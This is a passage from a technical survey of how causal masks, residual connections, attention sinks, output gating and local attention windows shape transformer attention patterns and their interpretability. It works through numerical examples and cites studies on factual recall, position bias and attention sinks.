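Steps 2 and 3 apply to each layer in turn. A causal weight matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, and so does any product of such matrices. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) calls this structure triangular and states that no part of the model may use a statistic taken over the whole sequence. For instance, a normalisation step that averaged over all positions would let later tokens affect earlier positions.

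The guarantee holds for every input and for any parameters the model might learn, so nobody has to test it by experiment. People most want to use it to explain the next-token prediction, but there it rules out none of the text, because the model makes that prediction from the last position, which can draw on all of it. In "Anna lost her", the mask rules out "lost" and "her" as sources of the state at "Anna", but all three words could have influenced the prediction "keys".

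### What an investigator gains

Later text cannot change an earlier state. If a model reads "Anna lost her" in one input and the same words followed by a hundred others in another, the first three states are the same in every layer. This is why a model can store the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuse them as it generates text.

Two prompts with the same beginning therefore share all their states up to the first difference. In "Anna lost her keys again" and "Anna lost her temper again", the states at "Anna", "lost" and "her" are identical, so any difference in what the model predicts after "again" must come from the fourth position. An investigator who copies states from one run to the other can skip the first three positions. In BERT, by contrast, changing the fourth word can change every state from the first layer on.

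The mask also lets information move only from earlier positions to later ones, such as from the second to the fifth. This halves the number of connections to consider in an experiment that cuts them.

### Following a fact by cutting connections

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used attention knockout to find out how a model completes a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They tested the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. Within a band of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), they stopped the last position from attending to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the remaining words. They moved the band through the model and recorded how the probability of the answer changed.

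Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%, while blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation ("is owned by") before the subject. This order was the same whichever came first in the prompt.

Geva and colleagues then examined the state at the last token of the subject, the only subject position that can draw on the whole name. They identified the 50 vocabulary tokens most strongly associated with this state. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Cancelling the early feed-forward updates at this position cut that share by about 88%, while cancelling the attention updates cut it by less than 30%.

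Attention in the upper layers then picked out the attribute that the prompt asked for. In 68% of prompts, the attention update at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token in at least one layer. When the last position could not attend to the subject, the share fell to 30%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked token from that state.

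A knockout can miss information that has already moved to another position. If facts about Beats Music reached the state at "is" in an early layer, cutting the connection between "Music" and "by" in a later layer would not stop those facts from reaching "by" through "is". Geva and colleagues call this leakage, and they blocked several layers at once to reduce it.

Part of this account depends on the model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 17 models. GPT and Llama models relied mainly on early feed-forward networks to fill in the subject's state, as in the original study. In models based on Qwen, the early attention layers contributed more. Two tests gave conflicting results for these models, since restoring the attention output in a corrupted run had a large effect but severing it had very little.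 The conclusion rests on a third, stronger test, which set the updates of five consecutive layers to zero.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read messages in which other copies of themselves argued for a different answer. To close the leak, they blocked attention to those messages from every later position, in every attention layer. On their scale, 100% meant that the block removed as much of the messages' influence as replacing them with neutral filler.

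| Model | Layers | Influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All global attention | 132% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Global and sliding-window attention | 117% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8 global attention, 24 recurrent | 80% |

The first two figures exceed 100% because the block moved these models further from the other copies' answer than the filler did, so blocking a message evidently doesn't have quite the same effect as never receiving it. In the Qwen model, a fifth of the influence survived, probably because recurrent layers carry a running summary forward and have no attention connections to cut. This summary still moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so later tokens can't affect earlier positions, but an attention knockout no longer blocks every route from earlier tokens to later ones.

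The same technique works on units longer than words. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied it to 20 solutions to maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each, from a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They blocked all later attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the predictions in each later sentence changed. Because a sentence can influence only later ones, the resulting map of arrows between sentences has no loops.

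Blocking attention may put a model in a condition it never met in training, so Bogdan and colleagues compared the results with a method that leaves the model's internals alone. They had the model rewrite the solution 100 times from a given sentence onward and looked at what changed. The two measures agreed only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement was expected because rewriting is noisy and also captures indirect effects, but a correlation this low still gives little reason to trust any single arrow on the map.

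Even so, these cuts can show which part of the prompt supports the answer, which a summary of the weights cannot. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* points out that the entropy of attention, one such summary, measures how widely the weights are spread but does not identify that part.

### The cost: "The bank was steep"

In "The bank was steep", the last word shows that the bank is a riverbank. In a causal model, the state at "bank" cannot reflect this. It is the same as in "The bank was closed", because it depends only on "The bank", which begins both sentences. More layers or more training would not change that. A two-way model such as BERT can bring information from "steep" into the state at "bank" in its first layer.

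A causal model can still determine which kind of bank the sentence is about, but only at "steep" or later, where both words are available. If a later position depends on the bank being a riverbank, attending to "bank" would only supply a state that has to fit both senses. The resolved meaning, if the model has computed it, is stored at a position that an attention plot labels "steep" or with a later word. A large weight on "steep" could therefore mean that the model is using its interpretation of "bank".

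An early state may also hold information that is of no use at its own position, because each state supplies content to every later position as well as helping to predict the next token. The word after "The bank" may well be "was", and information about rivers or money does little to predict it, though later positions may need that information. The subject states in the factual-recall experiments fit this pattern. The state at "Music" is computed without access to "is owned by", so it cannot depend on which fact the prompt requires, and it appears to hold many facts besides that one. Finding a fact in a state is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that fact there, or at all.

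### Why the mask favours early tokens

Stacking layers of causal attention has a less obvious effect. For example, a model might have two layers, no residual connection and four input tokens, with each position attending equally to itself and every earlier position. In each layer, the first position gives itself a weight of 1, the second gives 1/2 to each of two positions, the third 1/3 to each of three, and the fourth 1/4 to each of four.

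The first token can reach the final state at position 4 by four routes, since after the first layer its content is present at all four positions. The second token has three routes, the third has two and the fourth has one. Multiplying the weights along each route and adding up the products gives the influence of each token:

$$\text{first: } \tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac{25}{48}\qquad \text{second: } \tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac{13}{48}$$

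$$\text{third: } \tfrac14\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac{7}{48}\qquad \text{fourth: } \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac{3}{48}$$

A plot of either layer would show the last position giving a weight of 1/4 to each of the four positions. But the first token has more than eight times the influence of the last, and adding a third layer widens the gap.

| Influence on position 4 | First token | Second | Third | Fourth |
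|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After two layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| After three layers | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The imbalance comes entirely from the mask. Without it, every weight would be 1/4, and every token would have an influence of 1/4 at any depth.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives exact formulas for this case. In a long text, the influence of a token that lies a fraction $x$ of the way through, after $H$ layers, is

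$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}$$

relative to an average of 1. With two layers, a token 1% of the way into the text has 4.6 times the average influence, and one at the midpoint has 0.7 times. Even weights are also a fair description of a model before training, when queries and keys are random and the scores are close to zero.

Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes the same imbalance as a "runway" problem, in which early tokens have more room than late ones to refine their representations. But every position passes through the same number of layers, so the difference is in how many routes a token's content can take. Lee also reports a 2024 result by Barbero and colleagues that if two prompts differ only in their last token, their final states can become arbitrarily similar as the prompts grow longer. This is a problem because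 the model makes its next prediction from the last position.

### Convergence toward the first token

Real attention weights are uneven and change with the input. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that the drift toward the start occurs anyway. They study a network with attention layers only, one head per layer, and no residual connections, feed-forward networks or signals that encode position. Influence is the product of the weight matrices, as in attention rollout without the residual term:

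$$P^{(t)}=A^{(t)}A^{(t-1)}\cdots A^{(0)}$$

The theorems assume that the query and key matrices stay below some fixed size in every layer, and that the product of the value matrices stays bounded as layers accumulate. The results differ across three kinds of mask.

| Mask | Each position may draw on | Where influence goes as layers are added |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Itself and all earlier positions | To the first token |
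| Sliding window of width $w\ge2$ | Itself and the $w-1$ positions before it | To the first token, but more slowly with a narrow window |
| Prefix | The first $K$ tokens and all earlier positions | To the first $K$ tokens, each of which keeps some share |

For the causal mask, the exact statement is that $P^{(t)}_{i1}$ approaches 1 for every position $i$, and that the influence of any later token $j$ shrinks at least exponentially:

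$$P^{(t)}_{ij}\le C\left(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\right)^t$$

Here $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The assumptions keep the scores within a fixed range, so the softmax gives every permitted position a weight of at least $\varepsilon$. The first position can attend only to itself, so no other token's content enters its state. Each added layer therefore shifts at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the other tokens' remaining influence to the first token.

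A sliding window delays this process, because content from the start needs several layers to reach distant positions. With a prefix mask, all $K$ opening tokens share the role that the first token has under a causal mask. In each case, influence concentrates on the tokens that every position can draw on, directly or through other tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is also why attention sinks tend to form at those positions.

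The theorem describes a limit, and its bound can be very loose at realistic depths. In a text of 1,000 tokens, $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed 1/1,000, because the last position's weights must add up to one. Even if $\varepsilon$ is 1/1,000, tokens other than the first could keep 90% of the influence after 100 layers without violating the bound.

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to see whether the drift affects accuracy. Each input had eight labelled items followed by a query, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched the query. During training, the matching item was equally likely to be at any position. The tests kept the content the same and changed only the position of the correct answer. Deeper networks favoured answers near the start more strongly.

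Most language models also have a position encoding, a signal of each token's position, and the common kinds give nearby tokens more weight. One kind subtracts an amount $m$ from the attention score for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues calculate that, under this scheme, influence peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back after $t$ layers. With $m=0.5$, the peak is about 15 tokens back after 10 layers and 31 tokens back after 20. Although the encoding shifts attention toward recent tokens in each layer, adding layers moves the peak back toward the start of the sequence.

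### Position information from the mask alone

The same asymmetry lets a causal model detect word order without any position encoding. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) contrasts this with two-way attention, whose output at one position stays the same when the other tokens change places. Without an encoding, a two-way model computes the same state for "lost" in "Anna lost her" and "her lost Anna". In a causal model, the state for "lost" can depend on "Anna" in the first case and on "her" in the second.

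Later positions average over more tokens, which is one possible cue to a token's position. *LEDiT* (2025), a study of transformers that generate images, proves that under certain assumptions the variance of a causal head's output at position $i$ is proportional to $1/(i+1)$, so a network could learn to estimate position from the variance.

How much information about position the causal mask provides is less clear. Wu and colleagues trained two-layer networks on data in which the answer was always at the first or last position. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends, while those with only the causal mask learned to favour just the beginning. At least in these small networks, then, the mask did not provide a full record of position.

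### Residual connections and the U-shape

If influence really collapsed onto the first token, deep language models would be useless. Wu and colleagues left this mismatch between theory and observation as an open problem. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, address it by putting the residual connection back. Their update for layer $t$ is

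$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_tA^{(t)}$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the share that comes from attention and $1-\lambda_t$ is the share that stays at its own position. The four-token example already shows what this does. With $\lambda_t=0.5$ in both layers, the influence on the last position changes as follows.

| After two layers | First token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
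| Half attention, half residual | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The last token now has the most influence, the first has the second most, and those in the middle have the least, so a plot of influence by position is U-shaped.

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that three factors affect how much influence each token has at any finite depth. The causal mask shifts influence toward early tokens as layers are added. A stronger residual connection shifts it toward recent tokens, as does a position encoding that favours nearby ones. The proofs assume that, on average, later positions attend to later parts of the text, which was very nearly true of the averaged attention weights in the models they tested. Together, these factors often give early and recent tokens more influence than those in the middle, producing a U-shaped curve, but the theory does not require this shape.

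At infinite depth, collapse is no longer inevitable but depends on the sum of the attention shares $\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots$, again provided that the model's matrices stay bounded. If the sum is finite, every token keeps some influence at its own position. If it grows without limit, everything still collapses onto the first token. This happens even with a constant share of 1% per layer, so a residual connection alone does not prevent collapse. Any real model has a finite number of layers and therefore a finite sum, so the size of that sum is what matters in practice.

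To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated each layer's attention share from the sizes of the vectors involved:

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert+\lVert\text{Attn}(X^{(t-1)})\rVert-\lVert X^{(t-1)}\rVert}{2\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert}$$

$X^{(t)}$ holds all the states after layer $t$. If the old states have size 10, the attention update has size 2 and their sum has size 10.5, then $\lambda_t$ is about 0.12. These shares were used to predict each position's average influence on the model's next-token prediction, and these predictions were compared with gradients. The comparison covered 30 combinations of ten models, with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters, and several collections of text.

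The error measure is the average distance that influence would have to move for the prediction to match the measurement, as a fraction of the text's length.

| Assumed share of attention | Mean error |
|---|---|
| All attention, as in Wu and colleagues | 0.62 |
| Half, as in Abnar and Zuidema's rollout | 0.60 |
| Measured for each layer | 0.09 |

The measured shares cut the error by about 85% and beat both alternatives in all 30 combinations. The fixed half used in standard attention rollout gave almost as much error as leaving out the residual connection. In a separate test, Herasimchyk and colleagues strengthened or weakened the attention updates inside six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in influence in all 24 comparisons.

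For the models whose position encoding subtracts a fixed amount per token of distance, the prediction used no information about the content of the texts, so their average influence profile depends largely on position. In a single example, the first token's influence score may therefore be high only because the token comes first. Comparing that score with the usual score for the position would be a fairer test of whether the model used that token in particular.

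Chowdhury objects that shares measured in trained models cannot separate the effects of architecture and training, and so examined an untrained 24-layer model. Its gradients already formed a U shape, and the theoretical curve matched them with a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing the position encoding made almost no difference. Training widened the gap between the highest and lowest influence from roughly a hundredfold to a thousandfold.

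Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that Chowdhury's formula is a special case of theirs with even attention and a constant $\lambda$. In a long text, Chowdhury's formula gives a curve that falls from the start and spikes at the last token, while trained models show a broad rise toward the end. Chowdhury also found that training spread the spike over the last 10% to 15% of the text. The architecture seems to account for the high ends of the U, and training seems to account for much of the shape in between.

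### Under-use of information in the middle

The U-shape attracts attention because it resembles a known weakness called "lost in the middle". In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave language models a question and several documents, only one of which contained the answer. The models of the time did best when that document was near the beginning or the end, and markedly worse when it was in the middle.

The measured profiles are gradients averaged over many texts, and a model could retrieve a fact from a position with a low average. The profiles therefore don't establish that the causal mask and the residual connection cause differences in retrieval accuracy between positions. Chowdhury does not claim that the gradient measures retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work.

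There is also evidence that training data plays a part. In the labelled-item experiments of Wu and colleagues, accuracy was U-shaped when the network had a position encoding and the training answers had been at the two ends, but not when answers had been equally likely at every position, although the causal mask was the same. The mask does not block access to the middle of the input, and in 2024 Hsieh and colleagues improved models' use of the middle by estimating how much of each attention weight was due to position alone and subtracting it.

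## Attention sinks: large weights with little content

In large language models, the first token of a text often receives far more attention weight than its content seems to justify. Such a position is called an attention sink. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who reviewed more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, define a sink as a position that receives a large weight despite having little content, so a large weight alone is not enough. In language models the sink is usually the first token and sometimes a punctuation mark. In image models it tends to be a patch of plain background.

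### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when the text contains nothing the head can use. In that case, spreading the weight over ordinary tokens would add irrelevant content to the state. The head can avoid this by putting nearly all its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero. In a causal model, the first token is the obvious candidate because every position can attend to it.

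Many models place a start marker before every text. Later tokens can't affect the state at the marker, so it is the same for every text, and attention weight on it brings in no information about the text.

In the worked example, "her" attended to "Anna", "lost" and itself with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and their values were 6, 3 and 1. Suppose the text also has a start marker with a score of 5 and a value of 0.05.

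| | Marker | Anna | lost | her | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without the marker | – | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 4.8 |
| Weight with the marker | 0.930 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.38 |
| Weight × value | 0.047 | 0.278 | 0.051 | 0.006 | |

The marker has 20 times the weight of "Anna" but contributes only a sixth as much. Kobayashi and colleagues' length-based measure would correctly rank the marker's content as minor. But no measure of the marker's own contribution captures its other effect, which is to cut the head's output from 4.8 to 0.38, so that the head barely changes the old state.

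### What happens when a model loses its sink

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted language models to run on endless text with limited memory. The simplest approach is to store the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. They tested this on a 65,000-token book by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

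| What Llama-2-13B could attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 |
| The first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The first four tokens of a book help little in predicting its later pages, and line breaks help even less. The model needed tokens at the opening positions to absorb weight. Without them, the softmax denominator loses most of its value and the weights on all the other tokens jump, as the weight on "Anna" does from the second row of the earlier table to the first.

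Some models depended on their sinks much less. Losing the first tokens raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.1 to 17.9. Llama-2-7B needed about four opening tokens for a full recovery. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to training texts that had no consistent first token. When they trained a small model with the same learnable token at the start of every text, that one token was enough.

StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones, and ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens. It does not restore access to anything that has left the window. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, applied a 64-token version to models trained with unlimited attention. The models kept about 99% of their average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. But on maths problems that require a written solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's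 score fell from 75.6% to zero, and a 512-token window raised it only to 41.7%.

### When sinks form

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues trained small models under many conditions and counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. In their standard setup, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps. With too little training data, they didn't appear.

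Attention sinks hardly depended on the wording of the text. In the fully trained Llama-3-8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens. The figure fell to zero when the text was a single repeated token, because every position then has the same state and the first no longer differs from the rest. Sinks can also form away from the first position. When Gu and colleagues always put the same token in second or third place during training, the sink moved there.

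They also changed the attention computation. In one variant, they gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token, with a value vector fixed at zero. In another, they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each position separately, so the weights need not add up to one.

| Change to the model | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on the extra key |
|---|---|---|
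| None | 18% | – |
| Extra key, value of zero | 0% | 73% |
| Extra key, value of length 20 | 26% | 2% |
| Sigmoid, weights need not add up to one | 0.4% | – |
| Sigmoid, weights rescaled to add up to one | 30% | – |

The extra key attracted the weight only while its value was small. Once the value was large enough to disturb the output, training moved the sink back to the first token. The last two rows suggest that the sum-to-one rule is at least part of the cause. The result held in models with a billion parameters, where the sigmoid without rescaling cut the share of sink heads from 45% to 2.5% and made predictions slightly worse.

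### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Every attention layer mixes states, and over many layers and long texts the states can become hard to tell apart. A head that puts its weight on the first token adds almost no mixing.

To test this, they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured the effect on the states at other positions. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker. Part of the extra spread may come from the model breaking down generally, since a model can depend on the marker in other ways. In small models trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

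The theory also predicts stronger sinks in models that are larger or that train on longer texts. Small models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, though their losses were similar. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads in Llama 3.1 models that put an average weight above 0.8 on the first token. It was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. They describe the last figure in their introduction as almost 80% of the attention, but it is a share of heads.

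### Some sinks do carry content

A bright stripe on a heat map, where many positions attend to the same one, can come from an idle head or an active one. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image transformers. In one kind, the value vector at the sink was less than a fifth of the usual length, as in an idle head. In the other, it had a normal length, and the head added nearly the same vector to every position, which they call broadcasting.

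Interventions supported the distinction, since setting a sink's value to zero made little difference for idle-type sinks but changed the final states for broadcasting ones. Image transformers attend in both directions, so a sink can first gather information from the whole picture. A start marker in a causal model cannot do this because no tokens precede it, though a sink on a later punctuation mark could gather information from the tokens before it.

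Restricting the range of attention can also create sinks with content. Gemma-4 models process images and text, and most of their layers use a sliding window. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that in these layers the question was often too far from the opening text to attend to the usual sink there. A few image tokens became sinks instead. Their value vectors were of ordinary size and dominated the layers' attention output.

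### A learned term in the denominator

If heads need somewhere to put unused weight, designers can provide it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number $b$ in each head's softmax denominator, which lets the head "pay no attention to any tokens". With $s_j$ the score of position $j$, the weight becomes

$$\alpha_j=\frac{\exp(s_j)}{\exp(b)+\sum_m\exp(s_m)}$$

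As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards the share that goes to $b$ and does not rescale the rest. With $b=5$ and no start marker, the weights on "Anna", "lost" and "her" are again 0.046, 0.017 and 0.006, and the output is 0.34. The weights add up to only 0.07, so a reader can see that the head is nearly idle.

The extra term does not necessarily remove sinks from real tokens. Xiao and colleagues had already tried fixing $b$ at zero, and their small model still relied on its opening tokens. The gpt-oss models alternate between layers with unlimited attention and those with a 128-token window. In the 20-billion-parameter model, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that first-token sinks rose and fell from layer to layer, probably because the windows exclude the first token. The paper hypothesizes that the model still uses that token to add a constant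 vector, which $b$ cannot do because it has no value vector.

### Gating the output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, let each head turn down its own output instead. With $Y$ the head's output, $X$ the states at the attending positions and $W_\theta$ a learned matrix, the gated output is

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ gives numbers between 0 and 1, which multiply the output element by element. Qiu and colleagues compared several versions in language models with 15 billion parameters.

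| Gate | Average gate score | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% |
| On the output, separate for each head | 0.116 | 4.8% |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% |
| On the values | 0.221 | 29.7% |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% |

The sink almost disappeared only when each head could close its own gate for a particular query. A gate on the values can't do this, because it depends on the attended position, not the query. A gate that never fell below 0.5 left the sink almost intact.

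Adding a gate therefore does not guarantee a smaller sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained small models for 1,500 steps, after which the average gate score was still 0.686. The sink's share of attention fell from 0.316 to 0.261, but that share ranged from 0.089 to 0.455 across runs without a gate, so the paper calls the comparison inconclusive.

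Gating changes how a heat map can mislead. The weights in a gated model still add up to one, but a head no longer needs a sink to contribute almost nothing. It can put a weight of 0.9 on "Anna" and then close the gate, so that almost nothing reaches the state. The map shows a sharp focus on a meaningful word, and a reader can tell only from the gate scores that the head contributed little. The best-performing gate has a separate score for each element of the output, so no single number can correct the weights.

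### Are the remaining weights easier to read?

Qiu and colleagues measured accuracy and training stability, but not whether the weights had become a better guide to which inputs the model used. The most direct evidence on that question comes from image models, where researchers can check whether attention falls on the relevant object.

Zhang and colleagues examined ten models that answer questions about pictures. In seven of them, image sinks received between 24% and 81% of the attention from the question to the image. The keys of these sinks pointed in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink. Zhang and colleagues shifted the sinks' keys along that direction to the typical position of an image key, without changing the values. The table shows how often, after this shift, the most attended image token fell on the object the question was about.

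| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 47% | 99% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 16% | 97% |

The weight that the image sinks lost went to the text sink. The object received about as much weight as before, but the false peaks no longer hid it. *VisiPruner* (2025) describes a similar shift. In one example, about 95% of the weight from deleted image sinks moved to text sinks.

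A peak on the right object makes a map more plausible, but not necessarily faithful. In Pixtral, the peak usually fell elsewhere even after the edit. In the robot-control model from *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), a dozen image cells took 32% of the attention to the cameras, which made the maps unreadable. After the developers added learned sinks and spare tokens and trained the model further, the maps followed the grippers and the objects. This evidence is less formal than the evidence from Pixtral because the developers show the improvement in pictures, without a score. They also made several changes at once.

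### Deleting the sink and rescaling

A common remedy is to remove the sink's weight and scale up the others. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention to decide how much each token of an answer should count in training. It resets the first few weights to the average and rescales the rest.

Rescaling the weights after dropping the sink doesn't change how the other tokens rank within one head. In the example with the start marker, "Anna" has 2.7 times the weight of "lost" before and after. But rescaling raises the weight on "Anna" from 0.046 to 0.67, which makes a nearly idle head look the same as one with over twelve times the output. If someone then averages the rescaled maps over many heads, the idle heads count as much as the active ones. Dropping the sink without rescaling avoids this problem, provided the sink's value vector is small.

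Averages of the raw weights mislead in a different way. In a model like the largest Llama, they mostly show which tokens receive weight from heads that are contributing little. Like these averages, attention rollout ignores the size of the value vectors, so it treats weight on the first token as a transfer of content even when no content moved. This adds to the bias toward early tokens that the causal mask produces in rollout.

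Deleting a sink inside a running model is a much more drastic change, because the head then actually produces the larger output. Fesser and colleagues found that setting the value to zero at the idle-type sinks they studied was harmless, but removing the attention to those sinks was disruptive. Zhang and colleagues also forced the freed weight onto the image. The queried object received up to 2.6 times as much attention, but accuracy did not improve, and the output changed more than it had after the key edit.

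The weight on a sink can be informative. Barbero and colleagues describe a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. A large weight on the marker therefore means the previous token was not an apostrophe. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. Barbero and colleagues also suggest that the share of heads with a sink could roughly measure how active a layer is. By that measure, the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models are the most active.

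## Local attention: a window of permitted inputs

Local attention restricts attention by distance, unlike a causal mask, which restricts it by direction. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) distinguished global from local attention in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*. A global model compares each translated word with every source word, which takes a lot of computation for paragraphs and whole documents, so they tried comparing each word with only a small part of the source.

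### A moving window over the source sentence

Like Bahdanau and colleagues' model, theirs used recurrent networks. At step $t$ it has a state $h_t$ for the translation so far and a state $\bar h_s$ for each of the $n$ source words. The local version chooses a centre $p_t$ and permits only the positions in

$$[p_t-D,\;p_t+D],\qquad D=10$$

which is at most 21 words. In the fixed variant, $p_t=t$, on the assumption that the two languages have roughly the same word order. The seventh German word can then draw on English words 1 to 17. In the predictive variant, the model computes the centre from its current state, with learned parameters $v_p$ and $W_p$:

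$$p_t=n\cdot\text{sigmoid}\left(v_p^{\top}\tanh(W_ph_t)\right)$$

The sigmoid gives a number between 0 and 1, so the centre always falls within the sentence. For a 40-word sentence and a sigmoid of 0.6, $p_t$ is 24 and the window covers words 14 to 34. The model then multiplies each softmax weight, $\text{align}(h_t,\bar h_s)$, by a bell curve around the centre:

$$a_t(s)=\text{align}(h_t,\bar h_s)\,\exp\left(-\frac{(s-p_t)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad \sigma=\frac D2=5$$

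A word at the centre keeps its full weight, a word five positions away keeps 61% of it, and a word at the edge keeps 14%. The bell curve also lets training adjust the centre, because the weights change smoothly as $p_t$ moves. Since the bell curve multiplies the weights after the softmax, they no longer add up to one.

### Did the window make the weights easier to read?

To check the weights, Luong and colleagues used 508 pairs of English and German sentences in which people had marked the corresponding words. They made each model produce the reference translation and linked every German word to the English word with the largest weight. They scored the links by alignment error rate, which *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) defines as

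$$\text{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

where $A$ is the set of links from the model, and $S$ and $P$ are the links that people marked as sure and as possible. If people marked ten links, all of them sure, and six of the model's ten links match, the error is 0.4. The BLEU scores in the table come from a separate set of news texts.

| Method | Alignment error | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Global attention | 0.39 | 18.1 |
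| Local, fixed centre | 0.34 | 18.6 |
| Local, predicted centre | 0.36 | 19.0 |
| Berkeley Aligner, a dedicated alignment program | 0.32 | – |

Plots of the weights for a sample sentence were also visibly sharper for the local models. However, the models in the table differed in more than their range, so these results are not clear evidence that a window makes attention easier to read.

The global model used location-based scoring, which computes the weights from $h_t$ alone, without comparing it with the source words. Luong and colleagues say that this kind of scoring does not learn good alignments. Both local models used a content-based score, $h_t^{\top}W_a\bar h_s$, so the table can't separate the effect of the window from that of the scoring. Luong and colleagues gave no alignment error for a global model with content-based scoring, but they did report its translation quality. With the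 same score as the local models, global attention reached a BLEU of only 17.3, so the window helped. With a plain dot product, however, global attention reached 18.6 and the predictive variant 18.0, while the fixed variant trained poorly.

At each step the model reads in the previous German word and predicts the next one. Luong and colleagues also note in a footnote that they assigned the weights to the predicted word in the location-based model, but to the word just read in the content-based ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, that this choice can matter a great deal. On the same 508 sentence pairs, using a transformer with no window, they cut the error from 0.365 to 0.257 by choosing a suitable layer and reading each German word's weights one step later, when the word was already part of the input. That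 reduction is twice the gap between the global and the best local model in the table, and the local models already used the later reading.

Alignment error can also change greatly while the range of permitted inputs stays the same. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, measured an error of 0.60 for a global model translating the same sentences from German to English. Feeding the result of each attention step into the next reduced the error to 0.37.

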